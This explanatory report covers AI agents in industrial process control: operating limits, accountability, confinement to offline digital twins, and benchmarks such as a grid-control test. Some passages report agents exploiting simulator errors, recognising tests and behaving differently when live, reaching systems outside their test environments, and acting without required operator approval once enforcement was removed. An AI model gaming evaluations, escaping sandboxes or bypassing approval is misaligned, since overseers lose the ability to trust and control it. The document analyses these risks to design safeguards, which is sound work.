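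A faulty sensor can make a bad action look correct. If the thermometer reads 4 °C low, the PLC heats the air to 80 °C while the display shows a permitted 76 °C. The 3 °C margin does not protect against this because it covers only prediction errors. Allowing a further 1 °C for sensor error would lower the highest permitted peak from 77 to 76 °C, but detecting a broken sensor requires a second one. At Joo and Kim's plant, a humidity reading held at 0 per cent triggered a cascade of shutdowns. The plant's relative-humidity sensors are also unreliable below about 5 per cent, where it mostly runs. Six of the plant's calculated quantities depend on two unconfirmed assumptions about flow sensors, so errors can also spread.

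Slow drift is harder to spot. As the dryer's heating coil gets dirty, the agent might raise the setpoint by 0.2 °C a week to keep the product dry. After 20 weeks the setpoint has gone from 72 to 76 °C, and no weekly log looks much different from the one before. A limit on the distance from the last setpoint an engineer approved would catch this, and so would a chart of all 20 weeks, but an hourly limit on changes won't.

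Several agents can each stay within their limits and still cause trouble together. If four dryers may each draw 300 kg of steam an hour from a boiler that supplies 1,000 kg, their limits add up to 200 kg more than the boiler can supply. Agents can also work against each other, as when one raises the temperature to dry the product and another lowers it to save energy. Manditereza gives production managers the job of noticing when agents pursue local goals at the expense of the whole plant. He also recommends that linked changes, such as the feed rate and the downstream settings that depend on it, either all take effect or all fail. Even with both measures, a shared resource still needs its own limit.

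The envelope's author may also have failed to foresee something. Suppose the planning department introduces a product that scorches at 73 °C. The plant is in steady production, so the agent may still choose 74 °C. Manufacturing Today notes more generally that an adjustment can improve one product while pushing another out of specification. If the permitted plant state had included a list of approved products, the gateway would have blocked changes for the new one and prevented this loss. Such a list works only if somebody has realised that the product matters.

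### Stronger control, or responsibility without knowledge?

Supporters of human-above-the-loop control consider it stronger than watching because the checks run at machine speed. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), automated systems act in seconds, while meetings, audits and legal reviews take hours to months. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley would therefore build the rules into the system. At the dryer, the gateway can apply the same checks to all 1,008 possible changes in a week, which no operator could do. Joo and Kim's test offers some direct support, since every setpoint change during the runs went through the safety software. But the test covered only 14 runs on one plant, and it measured how well the software enforced limits, not how well people chose them.

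Critics say the person in this role is responsible for events they don't know about. If a batch takes four hours, the dryer produces 42 between weekly reviews, and all of them could be bad before the engineer opens the log. SiliconANGLE warns that as human control shrinks to occasional exceptions, problems are more likely to be missed. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described also applies here, perhaps more strongly, since a person who doesn't even watch the plant will struggle to judge whether last year's limits still make sense. Baum and colleagues accept that their account has to answer the "illusion of control" objection.

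None of this evidence compares similar plants under the two arrangements, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as control. The engineer has firm control over anything the envelope states and the sensors measure correctly, but very little over the rest until the next review. More frequent reviews reduce the possible loss. A daily check of the dryer would put six batches at risk instead of 42. Baum and colleagues present anticipatory oversight as an addition to live intervention, not a replacement, with conditions written in advance for when to bring a person in. An operator who can respond in time therefore remains valuable for failures the envelope can't catch.

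### Who answers for a permitted action that causes loss

The agent can't be held accountable for the scorched product, although 17 per cent of respondents to an LNS Research survey on supply networks wanted agents that were both responsible and accountable for their actions. LNS tells companies that they remain accountable for everything their agents do. Sharma assigns accountability to the function that approved the delegation, and Manditereza assigns it to one individual.

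Naming the person responsible is useful because it is otherwise unclear which department is accountable. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes organisations that split responsibility for an agent's model, infrastructure and rules among the product, engineering and compliance teams, which leaves none of them able to trace an action back to the person who authorised it. At the dryer, the engineer could blame the planners for the new product, and the planners could blame the agent.

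Baum and colleagues argue that the person who set the terms, even without having done anything wrong, owes an explanation to those affected because that person could have taken precautions beforehand. They call this duty to give reasons strict moral answerability, which is different from being to blame or having to pay. Luck still affects who owes an explanation, since two engineers may write the same envelope and only one may ever receive the heat-sensitive product.

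To find out where the fault lies, they distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. At the dryer, specification failed if the engineer never considered different products, and translation failed if a programmer entered the engineer's limit of 67 °C as 76 °C. Compliance failed if the gateway let through a change that broke the rule. Inspection failed if the first scorched batch appeared in Tuesday's log and nobody acted on it. The same engineer may give the explanation each time, but each failure needs a different repair, and someone else is often responsible for it.

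This arrangement can be unfair to the person named. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Ghanem argues that accountability requires real authority over the system and the information, competence and time to use it. An engineer with one hour a week to read the log and no power to suspend the agent lacks at least the time and the authority. The manager who set those working conditions should also have to explain the scorched product.

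## Why do some proposals confine the highest autonomy to an offline digital twin?

Some proposals confine an agent's highest autonomy to an offline twin because its mistakes there do no damage. Engineers can let it experiment freely while making every decision about the plant themselves. However, a limited search found no published autonomy scale that permanently reserves its top level for simulation. The closest sources either treat the twin as a step toward giving the agent authority over the live plant, or keep agents away from the plant but also give them little freedom in the twin.

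### How far the proposals go

Krans and Idzikowski come nearest to confining the highest autonomy to an offline digital twin. They expect a phase after today's monitoring in which agents refine control logic in a twin. They write that engineers "can review the logs before introducing anything into the real-world system". The word "can" describes expected practice more than a requirement.

Krans and Idzikowski see the restriction as temporary for most plants. They expect the first deployments to be in narrow, well-defined processes where models are reliable and errors do limited harm, and they expect agents to eventually update live control logic. In hazardous environments, they expect human oversight to continue no matter how well engineers have validated the agent. Such a plant might keep its agents in the twin permanently, but Krans and Idzikowski treat the amount of oversight as a risk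 decision.

In *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues apply a stricter separation to cyber defence for small nuclear reactors. They run agents on a simulated reactor control system kept apart from operational systems. People take part in decisions when an action would affect how the system behaves. Even in the simulation, the agents have little autonomy and cannot experiment freely. The one that looks for security weaknesses can only read, another drafts repairs, and both work through a supervising agent. The simulation is used for security analysis, not process control.

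ExxonMobil applies similar reasoning without a twin. According to Zheng and colleagues, the company's oil-field system only gives advice, so an error reaches engineers as a flawed recommendation they can catch. They designed the system so that individual workflows may gain authority, moving up to A3, as deterministic checks mature for small, reversible parts of the work.

The wait could be long, as IIoT World expects AI in manufacturing to still be an assistant in a couple of years, with people making the final decisions, unless the models change fundamentally. Even so, a plant that makes "Level 5 only in the digital twin" a permanent policy goes further than any of these sources.

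### The twin as a test for live authority

The more common proposal is to prove an agent in a digital twin and then move it to the plant. Honeywell's Russ Ford told BizTech that agents should go through digital twins, training simulators and other controlled environments before they receive production authority.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, makes simulation only the first stage of testing. Developers start by testing an agent on recorded or simulated data, including hostile inputs and unfamiliar conditions. They then test it on real hardware with inert materials, cautious limits and independent measurements. Next, the agent carries out bounded procedures under expert supervision, with stop conditions written in advance and enough repetitions to reveal its ordinary failures. Only then should it run unattended for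 longer or with more freedom. At the dryer, the hardware trial might use damp sand instead of product, with a separate thermometer to check the temperatures the agent reports.

The test can also grow with the authority at stake. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which concerns office software, requires that whenever autonomy level Λ₂ is higher than Λ₁,

|*S*(Λ₂)| > |*S*(Λ₁)| and *θ*(Λ₂) > *θ*(Λ₁),

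where |*S*| is the number of simulated scenarios and *θ* the pass mark. A plant might ask for 200 scenarios and a 95 per cent pass rate before an agent may trim one setpoint, and 2,000 scenarios and 99.5 per cent before it may run a whole dryer. The formula is a design requirement and engineers have to choose the numbers, so it guarantees that the test gets harder but not that it is hard enough.

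Some designs keep using the twin after the agent goes live. Siemens describes an autonomous factory that does this, and *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* uses the twin to check each move the agent proposes. If the agent finds no valid move within a set number of attempts, a conservative fallback policy or a human operator takes over.

*Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages in the development of digital twins: modelling a physical system, mirroring it with live data, intervening in it, and managing it autonomously through AI agents. The last stage needs a two-way link to the equipment, which an offline twin lacks.

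*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) argues against restricting agents at all. It deals with large research facilities, where outside users bring their own agents. Such a facility can't guarantee that a twin will predict complex physics correctly, so it should invest in hardware limits that work the same way every time and let the agents be as complex as their users like. The paper still recommends an accurate twin, mainly for transparency.

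Hardware limits work well for moving instruments, because a mechanical stop prevents a collision whatever command the agent sends. They are less effective for a dryer, because a steam cutoff that trips at a dangerous temperature protects the equipment but doesn't stop the agent from spoiling a heat-sensitive product at 76 °C.

### From the twin to the dryer

Suppose the plant adopts the strict version and asks an agent to find a recipe that uses less steam. The work has five steps:

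1. **Plant data flows into the twin.** A one-way gateway copies the dryer's temperatures, moisture readings and steam pressures, and nothing returns by that route. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* separates what a twin offers an agent into a representation of the plant and services through which the agent can act on it. A sandbox keeps the representation and replaces the services with simulated ones, so a command to open the steam valve moves only a modelled valve.
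2. **The agent experiments.** It tries a thousand recipes overnight, each on ten simulated loads, and ruins many of them. Nobody approves the individual trials. An engineer has set the goal and will read the results.
3. **One proposal leaves the twin.** The agent suggests drying at 76 °C for the first hour and 68 °C after that, and predicts a 6 per cent saving in steam with the same final moisture. The proposal includes the simulated results, the conditions the agent tested and the reasons for its choice.
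4. **Engineers review the proposal.** They use the plant's management-of-change procedure, the formal process for assessing, approving and recording modifications. They may approve the recipe, reject it or ask for more simulations.
5. **Conventional controls carry out the recipe.** An engineer enters it in the production software, and the PLC runs it subject to the usual interlocks. The agent has no part in this, so the dryer keeps working if the agent fails.

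The engineer is above the loop while the agent runs simulations, but in the loop when deciding whether to approve the proposed recipe for the plant. On ExxonMobil's scale, the same agent could have A5 permission in the twin and A2 permission at the dryer.

A single autonomy level therefore describes the arrangement badly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* contrasts a system that plans new experiments but needs a person to move the samples with one that runs an instrument day and night but follows a fixed protocol. It recommends stating separately who chooses the goal, who turns it into actions, what the physical controller can do, which limits the surrounding software enforces, how people measure success, and who answers for unexpected results.

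An AI's proposal is easier to review when the engineer can see what it changes. IIoT World compares reviewing these proposals to source control in software development, where a programmer sees which lines differ from the current version. An engineer who sees the old and new recipes side by side can notice that the first hour is hotter and ask why. That difference is harder to spot when the new recipe comes at the end of a fifty-page log.

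The plant might also prepare the items on a readiness checklist from XMPro, which covers documented human approvals, accounts with only the access the work needs, a sandbox path, and a rollback test from the past 90 days. The plant may answer "yes" to an item only if it can point to a document or a recent test date.

The first real batch is still an experiment, because nobody has run this recipe on this dryer. An operator should watch it, and the engineer should compare the product's moisture with the twin's prediction. If the twin predicted 9.0 per cent and the product comes out at 10.1, the plant returns to the old recipe and adds the result to the twin's data.

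Vendors describe live agents in similar terms. IndustrialClaw puts every action through a sequence of "propose, validate, execute", but its agents can adjust setpoints within an approved range and, on some controllers, deploy new control logic. A buyer therefore has to ask who executes the action. In the strict arrangement, an engineer executes it and the agent has no account on the control system.

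### The arguments for confinement

Physical damage is often permanent, whereas a simulation can be restarted. After an overshoot, the dryer's air cools down, but the scorched product can't be recovered. This is a strong reason to keep an agent away from irreversible actions, but a weak reason to confine one that trims a setpoint by half a degree on a tolerant product. Human approval doesn't make an action reversible, since engineers can still spoil a batch with an approved recipe. Confinement helps by replacing up to a thousand live changes a week with a few, which leaves time to examine each one.

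Agents also need trial and error, and the amount they need can be far more than a plant could allow. In setting out how it builds factory AI, Siemens says that action requires "Six Sigma confidence", a term that conventionally means no more than 3.4 defects per million opportunities. If an agent makes *n* independent decisions without a failure, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about

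3 / *n*.

The agent would need to make about 880,000 decisions without an error to support a claim of 3.4 errors per million decisions. The dryer agent can make 1,008 decisions a week, so a live test would take 17 years. A twin that simulates 1,000 decisions a minute would need about 15 hours.

Those 15 hours measure the failure rate in the model. If the twin misrepresents one real situation in a thousand, such errors are nearly 300 times more common than the failures the test is meant to rule out. A twin is therefore much better for eliminating bad ideas than for certifying a very low failure rate. The need for practice also doesn't justify permanent confinement, because an agent could practise in the twin and then move to the live plant. IT/OT Insider's *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, which promotes a vendor's software, argues that every control technology since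 the first simple controllers has earned trust step by step and that AI is doing the same.

Another argument concerns the randomness of language models. Ren and colleagues warn that random variation in an agent's output can make its decisions unreliable and that, without reliable checks before execution, the errors can damage equipment or stop production. Cumulocity's *Zero-Touch Operations* makes the same point about wrong commands to machines and concludes that agents must earn autonomy gradually. In the twin, however, the randomness is useful because it leads the agent to try more recipes. Only one fixed recipe leaves the twin, and the PLC will run it the same way every time.

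A live agent can also be made less random. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* sets its models' sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, to zero. This makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, but a slightly different sensor reading creates a new prompt, and a consistent answer can still be wrong. Randomness is therefore a good reason to check whatever the agent proposes, using methods such as confinement to a digital twin or a deterministic gateway.

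A stronger argument for confinement is that it lets engineers keep using their existing safety methods. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* distinguishes an automaton, which follows predefined rules in a predictable environment, from an autonomous system, which reasons as it goes under partly unpredictable conditions. Engineers can test an automaton against a list of the situations it will meet, but nobody can write the full list for an autonomous system. Confinement limits the autonomous system to design work in the digital twin and leaves the plant to an automaton that engineers can test this way.

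Tools for this kind of testing are improving. Rodiles Delgado and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generate PLC code and verify it. Rockwell Automation describes control software that engineers can develop and test without the physical controller, comparing a proposed change with predicted outcomes before they install it. The argument still depends on whether engineers can verify what the agent hands over. They can test a two-stage recipe thoroughly, but 5,000 lines of control code or a trained neural network may be too complicated to verify, even if it no longer changes.

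Finally, a compromised agent with live access could reach many machines. Krans and Idzikowski point out that manufacturers built older plant equipment for isolated networks, with limited authentication and no encryption. Newer designs are exposed in a different way, because separating software from hardware, which makes testing easier at Rockwell, also lets a company send new control strategies to its controllers without replacing them. An attacker who takes over an agent with write access to forty dryers can disturb all of them, but if the agent is confined to a digital twin, the attacker can disturb only simulated dryers.

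The attacker could still corrupt the agent's proposals. A corrupted recipe might work in ordinary conditions but fail on one product. An engineer who approved it for forty dryers at once would spread the damage as widely as a live agent could. A plant can limit the damage by trying each new recipe on one dryer first.

### When the twin is wrong

The most serious objection is that a twin may be wrong exactly when conditions are unusual. Krans and Idzikowski say that mathematical models that work well in the normal range can break down at physical extremes. This is a problem because much of a sandbox's appeal is the freedom to explore those extremes. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* lists coarse approximations of the process equations among the failures it analysed. In TechRadar's *The rise of the silver collar workforce*, Burkhard Boeckem, chief technology officer of Hexagon, warns that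 systems that perform well in simulation can fail in a real factory, where small deviations introduce risks.

Suppose, for example, that all the dryer's records come from between 65 and 76 °C, and in that range each extra degree shortens drying by 2.5 per cent of the time needed at 70 °C. A twin that extends this trend to 90 °C predicts that drying will take half as long as at 70 °C. On the real dryer, the product's surface may harden at 90 °C and trap moisture inside (case hardening). The records contain no examples of this, so another year of data from the same range would not correct the twin.

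Engineers can respond by showing how far each proposed setting lies from recorded conditions and by extending the range gradually. They might run one batch at 78 °C, compare the result with the twin's prediction, update the twin and only then consider 80 °C. This is slower than jumping to 90 °C, and it limits the bold changes that made free experimentation attractive.

The objection applies more strongly to live agents that use a twin to check each move, because an error in the model then passes straight to the equipment. A confined agent's mistaken proposal must first pass review by an engineer, who may know about case hardening, and then a trial batch.

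An agent may also exploit errors in the model, even when nobody intended it to. Let *s*ᵢ be the true steam saving of recipe *i* and *e*ᵢ the twin's error for that recipe. The agent sees only *s*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ and picks the recipe with the highest total. If the errors average zero across recipes,

E[max (*s*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ)] ≥ max *s*ᵢ,

so the winning recipe tends to look better than it is.

Suppose none of the thousand recipes saves any steam, and the twin's errors are independent from recipe to recipe and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of ten recipes will appear to save about 3 per cent on average, the best of a hundred about 5 per cent, and the best of a thousand about 6.5 per cent. The 6 per cent saving in the agent's proposal is therefore no more than chance would produce. Running each recipe on more simulated loads doesn't help, because the twin makes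 the same error on that recipe every time.

A partial remedy is to test the winner on a second model that other people built from different data. If the two models' errors are unrelated, a false saving will on average disappear in the second model. But if both rely on the same faulty moisture sensor, they may show the same false saving, and only a measurement on real product can reveal the error.

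A capable agent may seek out such errors. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If the twin counts a batch as finished when its surface reaches 9 per cent moisture, an agent may discover a recipe that dries only the surface.

An agent's ability to recognise a test matters most when good behaviour in the twin leads to authority over the live plant, since the agent could behave well in the twin and differently in the plant. If the agent is permanently confined to the twin, engineers are judging a recipe, and the recipe's effect on a trial batch doesn't depend on whether the agent knew it was in a simulation.

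### What review and delay cost

Reviewers may not understand a long plan. Ren and colleagues note that the steps of an industrial task often depend on the physical results of earlier ones, so a local error can spread through the whole workflow. If a start-up sequence has 40 steps and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the whole sequence is right only 67 per cent of the time. In the other third of cases, the reviewer has to find a faulty step that may look reasonable on its own.

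A signature at the end of a process is weak evidence of oversight. An Institute for Supply Management article warns that a human-in-the-loop arrangement can look fully instrumented while giving no real signal. It recommends that the people who oversee the process set the escalation thresholds, because this is closer to setting a process tolerance than to configuring software. Judging an agent's recipe requires the same process knowledge, which an IT department is unlikely to have.

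Engineers can ask for the plan in sections, each with its own prediction and test, and reject any section they can't explain. But the results that are hardest to explain may include the most inventive ones, so engineers who follow this rule will sometimes reject a good idea.

Confining an agent to an offline twin also gives up the benefits of reacting quickly. HiveMQ recommends that agents close to the machines make frequent, low-risk decisions on their own, such as adjusting feed rates within a validated range, sending parts to another inspection station or starting a lubrication cycle. Recipe changes and unplanned stops would go to a supervising agent or a person. Siemens insists that AI must work from the live state of the factory to move from analysis to action. An unusually wet load may take 40 minutes to pass through the dryer, while a change review may take days, so even the best proposal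 for that load would be approved too late to use.

The plant can recover part of this value by approving a rule instead of a single setting. In the twin, the agent could work out how the setpoint *r* should follow the moisture *m* of the incoming load, for example

*r* = 70 + 0.8 (*m* − 30),

with *r* always between 65 and 76 °C. Engineers review one line, and the PLC applies it within seconds. A load with 35 per cent moisture gets 74 °C without waiting for anybody.

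This works for disturbances that someone foresaw and a sensor can measure. It doesn't help when the reason for a change appears only in a shift log, so a plant that confines its agent loses speed and some of what makes the agent particularly useful.

It is uncertain how much plants lose in practice by confining the highest autonomy to an offline twin. IIoT World reports that Andrew Waycott, president of the software company TwinThread, said at the Hannover Messe trade fair in 2026 that customers had run closed-loop quality optimisation for five years with nobody adjusting the setpoints. This is a vendor's account of its own product. Systems running since 2021 also predate today's language-model agents, so their record supports giving live control to a narrow optimiser more than to an agent that plans its own work.

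Cumulocity, by contrast, sees the larger near-term opportunity at design time, when agents connect data sources and write analytics and integration code in hours instead of months. This work doesn't require agents to control a running machine. If Cumulocity is right, a confined agent could still deliver much of the near-term benefit to plants, although this is also a vendor's judgement.

### Keeping the sandbox closed

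All of these arguments depend on no command being able to leave the twin, but many twins are built to send commands. In the manifesto by van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, agents work with a model of the plant, and the twin translates between that model and the protocols of particular machines. This is sensible for a live agent because it keeps the agent from handling those protocols directly, but it also makes the twin a route into the plant. Anyone who turns such a twin into a sandbox has to remove the path that carries commands to the plant, along with any unused connectors and stored passwords that could restore it.

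A digital twin that is disconnected from the plant may still be connected to the outside world. Rodiles Delgado and colleagues build their simulated reactor system with Amazon's cloud services and use language models from several providers. An agent that relies on a remote model needs a connection to it and may be able to use that connection for other purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents under test had reached real systems outside their test environments. Hosting everything locally reduces this risk, but Krans and Idzikowski note that it can add cost and complexity.

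The plant should therefore test the sandbox's boundary before running an agent inside it. Security staff can try to reach the control network and the internet from inside the sandbox, and repeat the test whenever the network, the twin or the agent's tools change.

The agent's output can also affect the plant through the proposal itself. A table of times and temperatures that an engineer reads and types into the production software can contain a bad recipe, but it can't run by itself. A script can do other things when someone opens it on a plant computer. For recipes, the plant can limit proposals to a fixed list of fields with permitted ranges. Engineers have to read and test control code on a machine with no connection to the controllers, because copying it straight across would give the agent's output a direct path to the equipment.

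## How have AI agents performed in simulated and working plants?

AI agents have performed well in tests where software could check every step against explicit rules, and badly in a test where one of the measurements was wrong. Most of these tests were simulations. Joo and Kim's 14 runs on their test plant in Korea are a rare published case of language-model agents changing a real plant's setpoints. The AI that companies describe using in commercial production mostly advises people or optimises one narrow process without a language model.

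### A drifting sensor in a timber dryer

The clearest failure occurred in a trial at RISE, a Swedish research institute, where AI agents looked after a timber dryer in a simulated sawmill. The agents could monitor the dryer, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. In November 2026 the Swedish trade site etn.se reported that the dryer's moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings and that none of the AI models identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

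This kind of fault is hard to see. Suppose timber should leave the dryer at 12 per cent moisture, but the sensor's reading drifts above the true value by another 0.1 percentage points each hour. After 30 hours the screen shows 15 per cent when the timber is at 12, so the agent asks for more drying and the timber may crack. Each reading looks believable next to the one before it, and every setpoint is within its permitted range. Requiring an operator to approve the extra drying wouldn't help much either, because the operator sees the same 15 per cent.

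An independent estimate of the moisture, for instance from the weight of the load, would make the drift detectable. Engineers have a standard test for slow drift, the cumulative sum, which adds up small differences until they become too large to ignore:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (*y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ) − *k*)

Here *y*ₜ is the sensor's reading, *ŷ*ₜ the independent estimate, and *k* the difference the engineer is willing to overlook. An alarm sounds when *S* passes a threshold *h*, a method that needs no language model. With *k* at 0.5, *h* at 3 and no random noise, the alarm would sound after 13 hours, when the sensor is wrong by 1.3 points.

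Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator at RISE, thinks an agent's tools limit both how well it can perform, through what they let it see, and how much harm it can cause, through what they let it do. RISE is therefore working on ways to attach a description to each measurement, covering what it measures, where the sensor is, the unit and the plausible values. An agent could then tell whether a reading of 50 °C came from a timber dryer, where it may be normal, or from a cooling system, where it may be a sign of serious trouble. Unless the descriptions also identified which other instrument to compare, they would not expose the drift in the example above, because 15 per cent is a plausible moisture content for timber.

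It is hard to say how far the result generalises, because etn.se names neither the models nor the number of runs and reports no comparison with a human operator or a conventional drift test. The strongest models of late 2026 might have done better, or the fault might have been impossible for anyone to find with the agents' tools. The trial also came early in a longer project. *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), the project's entry at the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, lists SEK 11.8 million for the project, which runs from April 2026 to April 2029 and includes work on AI close to the process and pilots in production.

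### Recovering from a fault and holding a temperature

Agents have done better at planning a way out of a fault when they know the starting point and the permitted moves. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, from July 2025, Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London divide the work among five components:

1. A monitoring agent compares the sensor readings with the limits for the plant's current state, and starts the planning when a reading strays outside them.
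2. An action agent proposes moves that should bring the plant back to normal.
3. A digital twin simulates the moves.
4. A validation agent checks the simulated result against rules and, if the result breaks one, reports which.
5. A reprompting agent turns that report into a new prompt for the action agent, and the cycle repeats.

Their first test used finite state machines, which are maps of the states a machine can be in and the permitted moves between them. A small map for a dryer might have the states "running", "overheated", "cooling", "idle" and "warming up". If an overheated dryer may only go to "cooling", a plan that jumps straight to "running" is invalid. The researchers generated 180 maps at random, with 4 to 25 states and 4 to 300 permitted moves, and asked language models for a valid path from a fault to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, always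 found one within five reprompts. The open-source models were slower and less accurate.

That perfect score belongs to the whole loop, because a model could make a first attempt and five more. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all six fail is

(1 − *p*)⁶.

If attempts were independent, a model that gets only 60 per cent of them right would fail all six about 0.4 per cent of the time, and would have nearly an even chance of solving all 180 maps. In practice, the validator's report should make the next attempt better. Repeated attempts do no harm if the plant can wait.

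Ordinary software also handles this task well. A textbook search algorithm finds the shortest path through 25 states almost instantly and uses only moves that exist. A language model is more useful when some of the conditions exist only in written text, but the validator may then have no complete map to check the plan against.

The second test used a small physical laboratory kit with two heaters, and a twin of it. A language model set the heater power to hold a target average temperature while a lasting disturbance affected the two sides unequally. It performed about as well as a PID controller, which adds a term for the rate of change to the proportional-integral rule. The reprompting loop was critical for handling the system's nonlinear behaviour. An average is an easier target than a set temperature for each heater, because heaters at 50 and 30 °C have the same average as two heaters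 at 40 °C. A plant that already has a PID controller gains nothing from a slower, less predictable program that performs only as well.

The failures included lapses in following instructions and crude approximations of the heating equations. The researchers tested planning and temperature control separately, so neither test shows an agent choosing a recovery and then carrying it out on equipment. Nobody approved individual moves, which puts the human above the loop in this design. The equipment was a benchtop kit, where a mistake has minor consequences.

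### What the newer tests measure

More recent designs tend to give the language model a narrower role. *From Detection to Action*, from June 2026, uses a conventional program instead of the language model to process signals from sensors, actuators and alarms and decide whether there is a fault. When the program finds one, a planning agent queries a structured description of the plant for the affected process, the permitted moves, the conditions on each move and the operating limits. The language model then looks for paths whose conditions are satisfied and proposes the one with the least risk. Another agent turns that path into control actions.

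This arrangement suits language models better than continuously monitoring a stream of readings, but it makes fault detection depend entirely on the conventional program. If that program finds no fault, normal operation continues and the planning agent never checks the plant, so a drifting sensor that the program misses would go undetected.

Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis by itself in *Agentic4PDM*. They gave agents short stretches of sensor data and a list of possible conditions, such as a healthy bearing and several kinds of damage. The agents compared each signal with labelled examples of every condition, worked out which conditions they still couldn't tell apart, and proposed further measurements. The agents beat the other methods tested on bearing and motor data and on an unfiltered industrial test set from a customer.

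The researchers scored the agents with the macro F1. For each fault type,

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the agent's diagnoses of that fault that are correct and *R* is the share of real cases that it finds. If an agent is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports a cracked bearing, but finds only half of the cracked bearings, its *F*₁ for that fault is about 0.62. The macro score is the plain average over all fault types, so a rare fault counts as much as a common one. That is a sensible choice for a plant, where the rare faults are often the expensive ones.

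A high score does not solve the RISE problem, because the agent picks from a list that people wrote in advance, and a person or another system must still decide that a signal needs diagnosis. If a sensor drifts while the machine is healthy, the fault may not match any condition on the list.

*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) tests language models on a simulated appliance, measuring both whether they complete the task and how inefficiently they reach a diagnosis. Efficiency matters for supervision because an operator with four minutes to understand a fault can't use an answer that arrives after twenty unnecessary checks. The paper also draws lessons about selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer when it is unsure. An agent that declines can hand the problem to a person instead of making a guess that could send them to the wrong machine.

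The same paper lists other industrial benchmarks. FailureSensorIQ tests whether models can match types of failure with the sensors that would reveal them. In PHMForge, models call specialised maintenance tools, and AssetOpsBench tests how agents organise the work of answering questions about industrial equipment. A buyer can learn something from all three about an agent's knowledge and skill with tools, but none tests whether it can keep a process on target for days while the instruments age, which is closer to what an agent with write access would do.

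Yuchen Xia's University of Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, brings together five peer-reviewed studies with prototypes that connect agents, digital twins and automation equipment. The agents planned production tasks, issued commands and generated digital descriptions of equipment. Xia assessed whether the system could execute the plans, how much manual work it replaced and how often its output was correct, and reports high executability and correctness across the case studies. He notes that the agents depend on precise digital representations, the language models need a lot of computing power, and people still have to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

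These tests use different tasks and scoring, so they can't show how much the models have improved since the 2025 experiments. They do show that researchers are using models less as controllers and more as planners or diagnosticians, with conventional software on either side.

### Bounded authority in a grid control room

The most thorough test of enforced limits comes from electricity transmission. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for control-room operators that works on a digital twin of the Greek high-voltage network. An operator asks a question in ordinary language, and the language model chooses an analysis tool and fills in its inputs. The model does no calculations and has no direct access to the databases. Software between the model and the twin enforces four rules:

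1. Only tools on an approved list can run.
2. No request can use more than a fixed number of steps.
3. No action with side effects goes ahead until an operator approves it. Side effects include changing the state of the system, sending a notification and starting an outside process.
4. Every number in an answer comes from the calculation software. The enforcement layer inserts it with its unit and time, so the model never writes a figure itself.

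Each approval is a single-use token tied to the user, session, tool and exact inputs. If an operator approves a notification about one power line, the agent can't use that approval for a different line or send the notification twice. A lack of response never counts as consent, whereas a timeout does under HiveMQ's default settings.

The benchmark has 118 tasks, some of which include attacks or disruptions. These are of twelve kinds and affect the operator's request, the measurement data or the availability of the underlying services. In 590 runs, the main model chose the right tools 96.5 per cent of the time and completed the task 93.7 per cent of the time. In a separate study, Mylonas and colleagues ran every task three times on each of four language models, for a total of 1,416 runs. The four rules held in every run, and enforcing them took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

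The researchers found no violations in 1,416 runs and give an approximate 95 per cent lower confidence bound of 99.8 per cent for how often the rules hold. That calculation counts every run as a new situation, but the runs repeat 118 tasks twelve times each. Counting each task once lowers the bound to about 97.5 per cent. The statistics matter less than they would if a language model enforced the rules, because engineers can inspect the ordinary code that enforces them.

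The researchers then removed the enforcement layer and kept the model. In all 45 runs that required approval, the model went ahead without it, so its own caution had evidently not been preventing unapproved actions. Only 39.2 per cent of its answers contained numbers that the calculation software supported. These results are some of the best experimental support for keeping enforcement outside the agent. Mylonas and colleagues also cite NRT-Bench, a set of attacks on language models that operate a simulated nuclear plant, in which added guardrails helped some models more than others. By contrast, the four rules held equally well with all four models, although the models differed in ability.

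Obeying the rules doesn't ensure a correct answer. The success rate was 93.7 per cent, so about 37 of the 590 runs failed at the task while obeying every rule. The fourth rule guarantees a number's source, but a faulty meter would still supply a false number with the correct unit and time. The checks for missing data wouldn't catch the error, because the data would be complete.

In this design the agent can run analyses freely, but a human in the loop decides on anything with consequences. The benchmark tests whether the software waits for approval, but not whether a tired operator would approve the right actions. A compulsory approval step seems uncommon in this field. Mylonas and colleagues compared seven earlier language-model systems for power grids and found no such step in any of their published descriptions, though several descriptions don't mention the subject, so those systems may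 have one.

### AI in working plants

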